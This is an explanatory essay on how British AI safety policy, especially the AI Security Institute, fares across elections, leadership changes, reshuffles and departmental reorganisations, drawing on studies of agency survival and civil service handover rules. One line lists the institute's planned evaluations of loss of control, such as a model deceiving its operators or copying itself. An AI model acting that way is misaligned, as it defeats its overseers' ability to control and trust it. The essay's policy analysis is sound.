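# Continuity of AI safety policy across changes of government

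## What changes when a British government changes

AI safety policy is what a government does about serious risks from the most capable AI systems, through testing, research, rules and international agreements. British ministers created most of Britain's in 2023. Within a few months they recruited a research team, hosted an international summit, obtained promises of access from AI companies and set money aside, all without passing a law. Three prime ministers from two parties have since been responsible for it. Because so little of the policy has a legal basis, its survival depends heavily on who holds office and what they choose to keep. A change at the top of government can also take several forms, which remove different people and cancel different things.

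### What ministers built in 2023

The main body is the AI Security Institute (AISI, or "the institute"), which tests advanced AI models for the British government and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, named after the usual term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, and his technology secretary announced the Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Its job was to research safety, find new uses for AI in the public sector, and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities.

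In November 2023 ministers separated these jobs, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) explained in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The safety work and the research team became the institute. The other two jobs stayed with policy officials in DSIT, which Sunak had created that February. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the Taskforce, became chair of the institute, which kept the same external advisory board.

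The government announced all this in a command paper, a policy statement that a minister presents to Parliament. One sentence in the paper made the Taskforce the AI Safety Institute from that day. No Act of Parliament created the institute, listed its duties or gave it powers. Ministers described it as "a new institution established for the long-term", but it was formally part of DSIT, and a later minister could reorganise it as easily as any other team in the department.

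Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Three functions followed from that: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. An evaluation here means a structured assessment of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The department named four areas for the first ones:

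- abilities that would help someone misuse a model, for instance in cybercrime or in chemistry and biology;
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and harm to democracy;
- the strength of a system's safeguards against people trying to break them;
- loss of control, for example a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

The breadth of this list matters for later comparisons because a government could shorten it without closing the institute. The department said the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and had no say over whether a company released a model. The argument for having such a body inside the state was that companies were mostly checking their own systems, that outsiders could not verify the results, and that tests involving national security need knowledge only governments have.

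In the same month, Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit, a two-day meeting at Bletchley Park. AI companies there committed to share models with governments before public release, and 29 countries, by TIME's count, pledged to work together on the risks. The countries also agreed to a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The institute provided the report's secretariat, so it had international as well as domestic duties from the start.

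Besides the institute, the policy has four parts, each resting on a different kind of support. Pre-release testing, in which a government body examines a model before its developer makes it public, depends on the developer's consent. Companies had originally promised the Taskforce access to their models, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology could say only that it would seek the same for the institute. TIME reported that by July 2024 developers had agreed to share information with the institute, but on a voluntary basis. Testing could therefore stop without a British minister deciding to end it. In October 2026, ITPro reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the institute had "once again" received early access to major American models, wording that suggests access had been interrupted.

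Labour promised binding rules on frontier AI before it won the 2024 election but has not yet introduced a bill. In October 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still saying, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Because the promise has no deadline, ministers can abandon it simply by continuing not to introduce a bill, which makes it hard to tell whether they have done so.

International summits need governments willing to host and attend them, and their declarations are not legally binding. Britain's next large attempt is a summit in November 2027, where Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

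In 2023 ministers said they would keep funding the Taskforce at its 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much. They had to face an election by January 2025, and their successors were free to decide otherwise. In the latest decision, in October 2026, the government announced a further £120 million for the institute, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times.

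These parts can come apart. A government could keep the institute and lose the testing, or pay generously for both and never legislate.

### Four kinds of change

The Institute for Government, a London think tank that studies how the British state works, defines "change of government" broadly in *Preparation for government by opposition parties or leadership challengers*. The term covers both a new party taking power after a general election and a governing party replacing its leader, and therefore the prime minister, between elections. Reshuffles and machinery-of-government changes are separate events, but they often accompany a change of government and can matter just as much for a small area of policy.

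**A new governing party** brings the most complete change of the four. Every minister leaves office, as the Institute for Government notes in *Government reshuffles*, and the new prime minister takes over within hours of the result. Special advisers, the political appointees who serve individual ministers, leave too. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, their appointments must end no later than the day after polling day, and the Cabinet Office's *Model Contract for Special Advisers* (2026) normally ends them weeks earlier, when the pre-election period begins. Permanent civil servants are appointed on merit and stay in their posts, so the AI Security Institute keeps its researchers when an election removes the politicians above it.

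Much still lapses at an election. Parliament dissolves 25 working days before the vote, and all its unfinished business falls, including every bill that has not received royal assent, according to the Institute for Government's *Dissolution of parliament*. Governments usually hurry some bills through in the last days, but they need the opposition's cooperation and often have to drop contentious clauses. During the campaign ministers remain in office, but they should not announce new policy, make appointments or sign contracts unless delay would harm the public interest, so a body that needs a decision has to wait. Officials also assume before an election that anything the outgoing cabinet agreed could be reversed.

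The dissolution of Parliament in May 2024 had little effect on British AI safety policy. Sunak's government had held off from binding rules on AI developers and had no frontier AI bill of its own that could fall. The AI Safety Institute was also unaffected, because it had never depended on a vote in Parliament. But the lack of a statute also meant that nothing prevented the next government from closing the institute in July.

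When a new prime minister takes over from one of the same party, the successor chooses which ministers to keep. Since 1945, more prime ministers have taken office this way than through a general election. An adviser whose minister stays in the same office can stay as well. Parliament continues to sit with the same members, and bills already before it continue. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced under Keir Starmer, was before the House of Lords in October 2026 under Burnham.

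Officials expect a new programme after a change of party, but after a change of leader only some of the old programme stands, and the Institute for Government observes that officials may find it far harder to establish whether a particular policy is still in force. Leadership candidates have few staff and only weeks to prepare, where an opposition has years, so they usually cannot work out a position on niche subjects or even on whole departments. AI safety was arguably such a subject in July 2026. The likely result for such a policy is that nobody cancels or confirms it, and officials carry on under the last instruction they received.

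In a reshuffle, the prime minister and the governing party stay, and ministers change posts. Nothing lapses in law, but the department loses the outgoing minister's knowledge of the subject and, often, their personal interest in it. Since 1997, cabinet ministers have stayed in a post for less than two years on average. An adviser's contract is tied to a particular ministerial office, so if a technology secretary moves to another department, even on promotion, the adviser's contract ends and the minister has to reappoint the adviser.

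Michelle Donelan was technology secretary when the institute opened. Peter Kyle replaced her after the 2024 election, Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in Starmer's reshuffle of September 2025, and Kendall left when Burnham took office. Only the first of these three departures followed a change of party, and the second happened without any change of government.

In a **machinery-of-government change**, the prime minister reorganises departments by creating, merging, splitting or abolishing them, or by moving work between them. The Institute for Government's *Machinery of government changes* explains that there are few limits on this power. The prime minister does not need Parliament's approval in advance, and the order that usually follows takes effect unless MPs object to it. Officials generally move with their work, so the tasks and most of the people survive, but the old department's leadership,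 internal systems and established ways of making decisions do not.

The costs of reorganising departments are easy to underestimate because they are mostly invisible from outside. The think tank estimates that a new policy department or a medium-sized merger costs about £15 million upfront on average, and that the loss in productivity is sometimes far greater. A senior official who helped create one business department in 2016 said it took around two years to work properly as a single organisation. The institute has been through one such move, in July 2026, when Burnham abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and the Cabinet.

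### The record since October 2022

Sunak became prime minister in the middle of a Parliament. Liz Truss had replaced Boris Johnson on 6 September 2022, and Sunak replaced her seven weeks later, as the Institute for Government recounts in *Appointment of prime ministers and the role of the King*. All three were Conservatives. The events relevant to AI safety policy begin with Sunak's premiership.

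| Date | Event | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2022 | Rishi Sunak becomes prime minister | New prime minister, same party (Conservative) |
| February 2023 | Sunak creates DSIT | Machinery of government |
| April 2023 | Sunak announces the Frontier AI Taskforce | None |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit; the Taskforce becomes the institute | None |
| 5 July 2024 | Keir Starmer takes office after Labour wins the general election | New governing party |
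| September 2025 | Starmer moves his ministers, including the technology secretary | Reshuffle |
| 20 July 2026 | Andy Burnham becomes prime minister | New prime minister, same party (Labour) |
| 22 July 2026 | Burnham's government publishes its plan to redistribute DSIT's work | Machinery of government |

In 2024 an election replaced one governing party with another. In 2026 Burnham took over without an election. He had the support of 349 of Labour's 401 MPs, according to The Tribune's *Why Britain is getting new prime minister without general election*, and became party leader on a Friday and went to the King on the Monday. Yet the 2026 handover disrupted the institute's place in Whitehall more. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* shows that within three days Burnham had changed the ministers, abolished the department and moved the institute. Attributing a later gain or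 loss to "the change of prime minister" would therefore leave unclear which of these changes caused it. There was also some continuity. Narayan had been a junior minister in DSIT since September 2025, with a brief that included the institute, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026). He kept responsibility for AI after the department was abolished, and gained the right to attend Cabinet.

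The governing party has changed only once since the institute was founded, in July 2024. Sunak became prime minister before the institute existed, and Labour stayed in power when Burnham took over. The 2024 change was a mild test of continuity because the incoming party had campaigned for stricter rules on AI companies than the outgoing party wanted. No party hostile or indifferent to the institute's work has yet taken over from another. That could next happen at the general election Britain must hold by August 2029.

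## How to judge whether AI safety policy has continued

A new government can keep the AI Security Institute open but take away much of its work, or close it and continue the same work elsewhere. Judging whether the policy has continued therefore requires several tests. The seven main ones are priority, remit, funding, staff, access to models, legal basis and published work. Evidence for them appears at different times, so a judgement made in a government's first week can rest on only one or two.

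### The seven tests

An observer should record where the policy stands on each test in the outgoing government's last months, noting the source document and its date. Otherwise it is easy to compare the new government's record with its predecessor's promises.

| Test | What to look for | Where to find it | First reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | Rank of the minister responsible; attention from the prime minister | List of ministerial appointments; King's Speech | First day |
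| People | Who stays among ministers, advisers, the institute's leaders and its researchers | Appointment notices; departmental staff lists | First day for politicians, 100 days for leaders, two years for researchers |
| Remit | Which risks the institute studies, against the earlier list | The institute's published mission and research agenda | 100 days |
| Access to models | Whether developers let the institute test models before release | Developers' reports on new models; the institute's evaluations | 100 days |
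| Money | Annual budget after inflation; actual spending | Budget; spending review; departmental annual report | First budget |
| Legal basis | Whether a promised bill has appeared, or an Act has passed | King's Speech; Parliament's register of bills | 100 days for a promise, two years for a law |
| Published work | Research and evaluations begun after the change | The institute's website | Two years |

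The King's Speech opens a session of Parliament and lists the bills the government intends to introduce. In a spending review, the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years.

Whether a new government treats AI safety as a priority is the easiest test to check, and also the easiest to pass. Kanishka Narayan's promotion in July 2026 showed within days that the subject had risen in rank. But a government can promote a minister without paying researchers or obliging companies to share their models. A better sign is ministers giving something up for the subject, such as a place in a crowded legislative programme. That sign may be slow to appear after a change of leader within one party, because there may be no King's Speech for months.

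Ministers and special advisers leave automatically after a change of party, so the posts to watch are the institute's chair, its director and the heads of its research teams. A resignation from one of these posts may still have no political cause. Petrovsky, James and colleagues studied the heads of British executive agencies in *What Explains Agency Heads' Length of Tenure* (2017) and concluded that people recruited from outside central government are relatively hard to keep. The institute also competes with AI companies for staff, so some staff would leave under any government. How quickly the institute fills a vacancy, and whom it appoints, is more informative than the vacancy itself.

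The simplest way to judge whether the remit has continued is to check whether the institute still names, staffs and publishes on each of the four areas that the government set out in 2023, from misuse to loss of control. The earliest sensible time to check is about a hundred days after the change of government. One check is not enough, because changes can come later. The institute's name, for example, changed seven months after the 2024 election.

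Evidence about access comes mostly from the companies. When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, often called a system card. If the card names the institute and describes what it tested before release, that is good evidence of access, but a card that leaves the institute out is much harder to interpret. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six arrangements for governing AI, points out that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to provide a model. The institute could therefore lose a major developer's cooperation without any public record.

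Funding is harder to trace than headlines suggest, because a Budget or spending review often gives only a department's total, and a team inside the department may have no line of its own. The team's figure then has to come from the department's annual report or from a minister's answer to an MP's written question. It also matters what period an announced sum covers. The further £120 million that ministers promised the institute in October 2026 would average four times as much per year if it covered one year rather than four. The last check is whether the institute spent what ministers allotted.

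Suppose ministers hold an institute's budget at £60 million a year, an invented figure, for three years while prices rise by 3% a year. At the end, the money buys what about £54.9 million (£60 million ÷ 1.03³) bought at the start. That is about 8.5% less, although ministers can truthfully say they have not cut the budget. The institute would need £65.6 million to keep its original buying power. If its own costs, which are largely researchers and computing, rose by 6% a year, it would lose 16% of its buying power.

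The institute has no basis in statute, so the legal test of continuity is whether a promise to legislate survives. That promise can advance from a line in a King's Speech to a bill and then to an Act. It has no deadline, so an observer needs to set one. Two years is reasonable because a five-year Parliament is nearly half over by then. By that rule, Labour's promise of binding rules on frontier AI had lapsed by July 2026, even if ministers still intend to keep it.

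Published work takes the longest to show a change in policy. Reports published in a government's first six months mostly describe research that its predecessor funded, so only projects begun after the change of government should count. The subjects of the reports matter as much as their number, because a narrower remit eventually leads to a narrower range of reports. Continued use of Inspect, the institute's open-source toolkit for running evaluations, is poor evidence that the government still supports the work, because anyone with a copy could keep using it if the institute closed.

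A useful verdict reports results by test, for instance "funding and senior staff kept, remit narrower, access unknown", because a single score for all seven would hide important differences between them. Money, people and access determine whether the work can go on this year. An institute with a full budget and no access could still do research, but it could not test a new model before its public release. Legal basis has little effect on daily work but a large effect on how easily the next government could stop the work.

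### Names, work and computing

The Food Standards Agency, a British regulator, survived the 2010 change of government but lost some of its responsibilities. Labour had set it up in 2000 after a decade of food scares. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2016) recounts press reports after the 2010 election that the new coalition was considering abolishing it. Departments led by ministers then took back responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food is what its seller claims. Horse meat later turned up in ready meals labelled as beef, and the National Audit Office and the chair of the relevant parliamentary committee linked that scandal to the 2010 changes. Anyone who had checked only whether the agency still existed would have missed its loss of responsibilities until the scandal.

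The opposite mistake is to assume that an agency's work ends when the agency closes. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) describes two American science agencies that Republicans set out to close in the mid-1990s. The Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service stopped being an independent agency, but most of its people and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. A list of abolished agencies would include both, although the practical results were very different.

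A new name is even weaker evidence. Replacing "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's title removed no research by itself, so it matters more whether the list of risks became shorter at the same time. Greasley and Hanretty do argue that a body's reputation attaches to its name and record, and that renaming it can force outsiders to reassess their view of it. That could harm an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation from companies and foreign governments, but the harm would show up in the institute's access and needs separate evidence.

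Spending on computing is easy to confuse with spending on safety because politicians often announce the two together. Labour's cancellation of computing projects in 2024 reduced safety research only to the extent that safety researchers were due to use the machines. Likewise, a new supercomputer may do nothing for the institute. The Frontier AI Taskforce's initial £100 million also covered work other than safety, so comparing the institute's later budgets with that sum would exaggerate any cut.

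### How long public bodies last

Political scientists have studied the survival of public bodies for decades, mainly by recording when each one began and ended and looking for what raised the risk of ending. Their central measure is the hazard rate, the chance that a body that has survived so far will end in the coming year. They disagree about how a new government affects this rate, partly because they studied different bodies in different political systems.

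Lewis used the federal government's official manual to list 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59%) no longer existed. His article gives the share as 62%, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* has the correct figure. His main analysis covers 6,477 agency-years, one for each year that each agency existed, so on average about 3.9% of agencies ended each year.

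If a body faces a 4% chance of closure every year, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.96 to the tenth power, or about 66%. At 2% a year the chance rises to 82%, and at 6.7% it falls to 50%. This assumes that the risk stays the same every year. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that it changes as an agency ages, because politicians learn over time whether the agency serves them well, and closing it is costly and hard to reverse.

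Lewis's statistical model estimates how much each circumstance multiplies an agency's risk of ending. The risk was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began, which would raise a 4% risk to the 6.7% in the illustration. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. The risk was highest when one party had controlled both the White House and Congress when the agency began and the other party now controlled both. The arrival of a new administration, regardless of party, had a smaller effect, and the evidence for it was weak.

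These results suggest that party affects whether an agency survives and that a statute helps protect it. But the White House changed party only six times in Lewis's period, and an American president normally needs Congress to abolish a statutory agency, while a British prime minister with a Commons majority can usually pass a repeal. If a statute does protect an agency in Britain, it does so mostly by delaying abolition, drawing publicity and making the government argue its case in Parliament.

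Greasley and Hanretty tested the party effect on 723 British public bodies that operated at some distance from ministers between 1985 and 2008, such as regulators, advisory committees and public corporations. They counted mergers, splits and reorganisations as endings, and found 420 endings in 5,713 agency-years, or about 7.4% a year. This does not show that British bodies are more fragile than those Lewis studied, because the broad definition accounts for an unknown part of the gap between the two figures.

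They expected political change to have a large effect, because little can stop a new majority in the Commons, but found almost none. They used the text of annual budget speeches to place each government on a left–right scale, then measured the distance between the government that had created a body and the one now in office. A typical increase in that distance raised the risk of a body being ended by 0.1%, with a margin of error from roughly 11% less risk to 12% more. Bodies that regulated an activity faced about half the risk of bodies that represented interest groups, and right-wing governments ended more bodies than left-wing ones when public debt was at average levels.

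The paper offers three explanations for the missing effect. British governments may not design bodies to serve their own party. Each party may hold back for fear that the other will retaliate. Or public bodies may adapt to new ministers just enough to make closing them unnecessary. The last possibility is the most important for judging the AI Security Institute. If it is right, a body's survival is weak evidence that its earlier purpose has survived, and the judgement must rest mainly on the remit test.

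Although the sample is large, Britain's governing party changed only once in those years, in 1997, across eight governments. The left–right measure also captures movement within a party's time in office, so the finding does not rest entirely on that one handover. Still, it is weak evidence that a change of party is generally harmless. O'Leary (2015) examined the next such change, when the coalition announced a radical reduction in public bodies in October 2010. He too found no significant effect from political turnover. Advisory bodies were five times more likely than other types to be listed for abolition or merger.

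A third British study suggests that individual ministers affect whether agencies survive. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016) followed executive agencies, which carry out a department's services under their own chief executives, from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted heavy media attention. Agencies that missed performance targets were no more likely to be ended, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on the government's budget were somewhat less likely to be ended.

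This need not contradict Greasley and Hanretty. A minister may want to make a mark whether the predecessor came from the other party or the same one. If so, a public body faces the risk at every reshuffle, and reshuffles are far more common than changes of party. Scott (2020), in *Why sacking incompetent ministers like Gavin Williamson isn’t always a good idea*, reported that cabinet ministers who left their posts in the 2010s had held them for 757 days on average. At that rate, a body would serve about five ministers in ten years. Three secretaries of state had left before the institute was three years old. It also gets the kind of press coverage that James and colleagues associate with higher risk.

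### Why the institute fits these studies loosely

The institute would not have qualified for any of the main samples. Lewis left out research institutions and offices too small to appear in the government manual. Greasley and Hanretty left out units under direct ministerial control. James and colleagues studied executive agencies, which come closest because they remain part of a department, but the institute is a team inside a department, not an executive agency. A minister can halve such a team, move its best people or change its instructions, and these researchers would not have recorded any of those changes as an ending.

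Whether the institute has already "ended" depends on the definition. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and function had all changed, but not if it had only changed its name or moved whole into another organisation. The institute has already changed its name and location. If a researcher decided that its function had changed too, they could apply Lewis's rule strictly and count the institute as terminated, even though its staff were still testing models.

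The yearly rates of 4% and 7% therefore cannot be used to predict whether the institute will survive. Some more modest lessons do apply to it. Legal form can affect survival, a new minister can be as great a risk as a new party, and a body may last because it has agreed to do something different.

### The "strained" rating

Rost's paper, published in April 2026, assesses the institute directly. Rost heads the Superintelligence Governance Institute, a research organisation in Portland, Oregon. He rated six arrangements for governing AI, from American sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary commitments, on six qualities drawn from political theory. One was institutional resilience, meaning the ability to keep working under stress, with backups and no single point of failure. He rated the institute's resilience as strained, on a scale of strong, adequate, strained and failing.

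He gives four reasons: the institute has no legislative basis, it changed its name within 15 months, politicians rather than technical experts changed its scope, and nothing would replace it if it failed or lost political support. He cites Inspect as a partial safeguard, since it would remain available.

The lack of a statute is a good reason for concern, and Lewis's finding about agencies created by executive action supports it, with the caution about Britain noted above. The change of name adds little to that concern. The institute had by then survived a change of governing party, which is some evidence of resilience. The change of scope is more serious, but it is not necessarily a sign of fragility, because elected ministers are supposed to set a public body's priorities. Rost also uses the same episode to lower the institute's ratings for legitimacy and for the public's ability to challenge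 those in power, so one event affects three of his six ratings.

Rost's claim that nothing would replace the institute makes it hard to rate on his own scale. The paper's appendix defines a "strained" arrangement as one whose backups are untested or limited in capacity, and a failing one as having "single points of failure, no redundancy, demonstrated fragility". If nothing would replace the institute, the wording on redundancy points to a failing rating, but the institute's survival through 2024 counts against "demonstrated fragility", so the evidence falls between the two grades. Rost lists three of his ratings as borderline, but not this one.

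Rost made all the judgements alone and offers his patterns as hypotheses, and he acknowledges that a second rater might judge differently. He also assessed design more than performance. He gave the British institute and the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices the same "strained" rating, although the latter has a firm legal basis, because it had lost about 15% of its workforce. This shows how little a statute guarantees. "Strained" fairly describes the British institute's exposure, but it is much less useful as a measure of damage, and the rating predates July 2026, when the institute lost its department but stayed open.

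### Separating a new government from other causes

A new government does not necessarily cause the policy changes that follow its arrival. The best evidence that it did is a document in which the new ministers make the decision. For instance, Burnham's government published a reorganisation plan in July 2026 that clearly shows it decided to move the institute. The £120 million that Burnham's ministers promised in October 2026 is harder to attribute to the change of government, because a different prime minister facing the same developments in AI might have promised it too.

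Where no such document exists, the next step is to check the timing. A cut that the outgoing government had already planned should be attributed to that government, even if its successor carries it out. The baseline should therefore include plans as well as current spending, such as the long-term funding that ministers promised in 2023. A successor who spent less would depart from that plan but would not necessarily break the promise, because the funding depended on the institute showing that it still needed the money.

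Tight budgets usually affect other programmes too. If the institute and the other research programmes in its department each lose about 5%, pressure from the Treasury is a better explanation than hostility to AI safety, but if only the institute is cut, ministers probably singled it out. Similarly, when ministers close a body during a broad campaign against public bodies, its subject may not be the reason. Civil Service World's *'Disruptive and damaging to morale'* reported the Institute for Government's finding that the number of advisory bodies fell from 500 in 2010 to just over 100 about twelve years later. Ministers can hardly have formed a considered view of every subject those bodies covered. The think tank concluded that in several prominent cases they had not properly understood what a body did before they scrapped it.

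The effects of public debt and politics are hard to separate completely. Greasley and Hanretty found that debt made closures more likely under left-wing governments than under right-wing ones, and that its effect varied with a body's age. Carpenter and Lewis's model of American agencies predicts fewer closures when deficits are high, because ending an agency has its own costs. Financial trouble therefore does not reliably lead to closure. For a small team, a frozen budget like the one in the illustration above is more likely, and an observer who waits for a closure will miss it.

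Comparing countries can help show whether a policy changed because of foreign pressure or domestic politics. In January 2025 a new American president revoked his predecessor's federal requirements on AI safety. In February the United States and Britain both declined to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit, and the British institute changed its name. Labour's own preferences, a wish to stay close to Washington and a real shift in the risks could each explain that timing. Domestic politics would be a weaker explanation if similar institutes changed in the same months in countries where the government had not changed. Minutes, speeches or testimony that proposed the change before January 2025 would strengthen the domestic explanation.

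Events in AI can also lead any government to change its policy. Rost cites the institute's finding that frontier models could complete cybersecurity tasks that would normally require more than ten years of professional experience. A result like that gives ministers of any party a reason to spend more on security research. Two useful checks are whether the opposition was asking for the same thing at the time and whether the institute's researchers had proposed it before ministers did. If both had, the new government may have done no more than agree to it.

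The governing party has changed only once since the institute began, so no statistical method can settle these questions. For the later tests, the government under study may also have left office by the time the evidence arrives. Keir Starmer's government reached its second anniversary on 5 July 2026, and Burnham replaced him fifteen days later. Much of the research that began under Starmer will therefore appear under Burnham, whose two-year assessment is not due until July 2028.

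## How officials hand the policy over, and who stays

Power in Britain usually changes hands overnight, and permanent civil servants hand each policy over to the new government. They start preparing months before polling day by meeting the opposition, and finish by giving each new minister a briefing file. These steps preserve most of what a department knows about a subject such as frontier AI. But they are designed for general elections, and several don't happen when a governing party changes its leader between elections.

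### Access talks

Access talks are confidential meetings before a general election in which senior civil servants learn the opposition's plans. The leader of the opposition requests them, and the prime minister by convention agrees but decides when they can start, so the time available varies widely. According to the Institute for Government's *Access talks with the civil service*, Gordon Brown gave the Conservatives 15 months before the 2010 election, while Theresa May authorised talks on the day she announced the 2017 election, which left Labour 51 days. The UK government's *General Election Guidance 2024* (2024) records that Rishi Sunak allowed contact from 11 January 2024, which gave Labour nearly six months.

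The talks have a narrow purpose. Under the Cabinet Office's *Cabinet Manual* (2011), the government's own account of the conventions it follows, shadow ministers may ask how a department is organised and tell officials about changes they would make to it. Officials may ask what the opposition's policies would involve, but they do not normally comment on them or give advice. Ministers do not attend and receive no report of the discussion. Parts of the manual are out of date, but this part still applies, as Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds confirmed in a November 2024 written answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Service* (2024).

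Information therefore flows mostly from the opposition to the department. A party that plans a bill on frontier AI can tell officials, who can start working out what the bill would need. It should not expect officials to share unpublished test results or their opinion of whether the bill would work. Shadow ministers have sometimes given officials legislation they had drafted privately, and a party that wanted to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing could save time by doing the same.

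A small subject may barely come up in talks with the opposition. The Institute for Government found in 2014 that smaller departments tended to hold fewer than five of these meetings and larger ones about seven. DSIT had a budget of £13.9 billion in 2025–26, including £8.8 billion for the research funding body UKRI, according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026). With so few meetings to cover a department of that size, a testing team might get a few minutes. Public bodies at arm's length from ministers can hold their own talks with the opposition, but the AI Security Institute is part of DSIT and has to rely on the permanent secretary, the department's most senior official, to raise its work.

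Personal contact may be worth more than the information exchanged. Ed Balls, who advised Brown in opposition, claimed to have met the Treasury's permanent secretary once or twice a week in the year before the 1997 election, for two or three hours at a time. But shadow ministers do not always get the posts they have shadowed, as the think tank's *General election access talks* warns permanent secretaries, so even a good relationship can be wasted.

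### The campaign and the first day

The UK's 2024 pre-election period began on 25 May, about six weeks before the vote. The government told departments to carry on with routine business, so the institute's researchers could keep working. A large or contentious computing contract would probably have had to wait under the usual limits on new decisions.

Senior appointments stopped almost completely. Departments had to freeze any that were likely to be sensitive, even if the candidate had accepted a written offer to start after the election. They also had to delay new open competitions for senior civil service posts. If someone's term ended during the campaign, the department could normally extend it or leave the post empty until new ministers had decided. A body that competes with AI companies for its leaders could lose a candidate because of two months of uncertainty.

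Most special advisers' contracts ended by 30 May, five weeks before polling day. After that, they had no more access to papers and officials than any member of the public. An adviser who had followed the government's discussions with AI companies all spring could not look up the notes in June, and had no successor yet to pass them to.

The rules also reduce what outsiders can see. During a campaign, departments stop updating blogs that comment on government policy, launch almost no consultations, and keep officials away from events where someone might ask about future policy. If the institute says little in public during an election, that is therefore poor evidence that its work has slowed.

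Officials write briefs for each government that might take office. The Institute for Government's *How the civil service prepares for a general election* describes how they study the manifestos and work out what each would mean for their department. Before the 2010 election, a few officials began 18 months ahead, though most of the work took place in the last six months. Some of this work is inevitably for governments that never take office. In 1992, before Labour lost the election, Robin Butler, then the country's most senior civil servant, sent its leader, Neil Kinnock, questionnaires on subjects as practical as his living arrangements, Jeraj and Clarke-Ezzidio (2023) recount in the New Statesman.

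In 2024, a brief on AI safety for a Labour government would have started from the party's promise of binding rules, while one for a returning Conservative government would have started from Sunak's decision to hold off on them. Both would have described the same AI Safety Institute, staff and agreements with developers. Officials can prepare this factual material well whichever party wins.

New ministers receive their briefs on their first day, but they may not read them. Nick Macpherson, a former permanent secretary at the Treasury, told the Institute for Government that officials prepared around 300 pages for Gordon Brown when he became chancellor in 1997. He suspects Brown read almost none of them. Jacqui Smith, a former home secretary, praised the mix of reading and meetings that some departments offered. For a team the size of the institute, a single page listing the decisions due in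 the next three months is likely to be more useful than a full history.

### The rule on predecessors' papers

A new minister may not normally see papers that reveal what a minister from a different party thought, or what officials advised that minister to do. Margaret Thatcher published the guidance behind this rule in January 1980, in a written answer recorded in Hansard as *Cabinet Papers*. Its stated aim is to protect former ministers from political embarrassment. The rule probably has another benefit, because ministers who expected their rivals to read their files might stop asking for frank advice or writing things down.

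Departments cannot restart all their work after every election, so officials have some discretion over what they show new ministers. They may show the new minister a report that the former minister saw but had not yet acted on. They may also summarise an issue and the action taken, while keeping the original papers closed. The Cabinet Office says the Foreign Secretary will often see papers needed for continuity in diplomacy. This exception for the Foreign Secretary does not clearly cover AI summits, because the technology department did much of the work on them.

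Cabinet papers are handled more strictly. When a new government forms, departments destroy the copies they issued to the old ministers. The Cabinet Secretariat keeps the official record, but current ministers need the Cabinet Secretary's approval to see a previous administration's documents.

In July 2024, new ministers could read the 2023 command paper and probably the AI safety institute's technical reports. Any advice to Michelle Donelan on whether to regulate AI developers would have stayed closed to them, along with her comments on it, though officials could still make the same arguments in a new paper. Incoming ministers therefore get the facts but not all of the reasoning, and may reopen a question that their predecessors had settled for a good reason.

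### When the prime minister changes between elections

Under the Cabinet Manual, the governing party chooses a successor when a prime minister with a majority resigns. The manual contains no equivalent of access talks for the candidates.

| Step | New governing party after an election | New prime minister from the same party |
|---|---|---|
| Access talks | The prime minister authorises them in advance | None |
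| Limits on new decisions | Apply throughout the campaign | Do not apply to a leadership contest |
| Briefs for each possible government | Officials can work from manifestos | Officials have no new election manifesto to work from |
| First-day briefing | For every minister | For ministers new to their posts |
| Predecessors' papers | Closed, with exceptions | Open, because the rule covers only a different party |

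The time available can be very short. Margaret Thatcher left office six days after announcing her resignation on 22 November 1990, whereas Tony Blair gave 48 days' notice in 2007. The lack of talks matters most when the new prime minister intends to reorganise departments, because officials are supposed to learn of such plans in access talks. The weekend before Andy Burnham took office in July 2026, the press reported that DSIT would probably disappear, and the manual provided for no meeting at which officials could have learned of the plan earlier.

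The last row of the table shows the opposite effect. Because Burnham and Keir Starmer belong to the same party, the rule on papers did not stop Burnham's ministers from reading the advice given to Starmer's. A change of leader within a party gives officials less time to prepare, but it lets them tell the new minister much more. This is a considerable advantage for a technical subject with a short history, but only if someone asks for the earlier advice.

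### What impartial officials can and cannot preserve

The UK government's *Civil Service code* requires officials to serve the government of the day to the best of their ability, whatever its party, and to act so that a future government could trust them equally. They must also keep accurate records and present the evidence truthfully, including inconvenient facts. These duties allow officials to carry knowledge from one government to the next. A researcher who tested a model under Sunak could explain the results to a Labour minister and keep working with the same contact at the developer.

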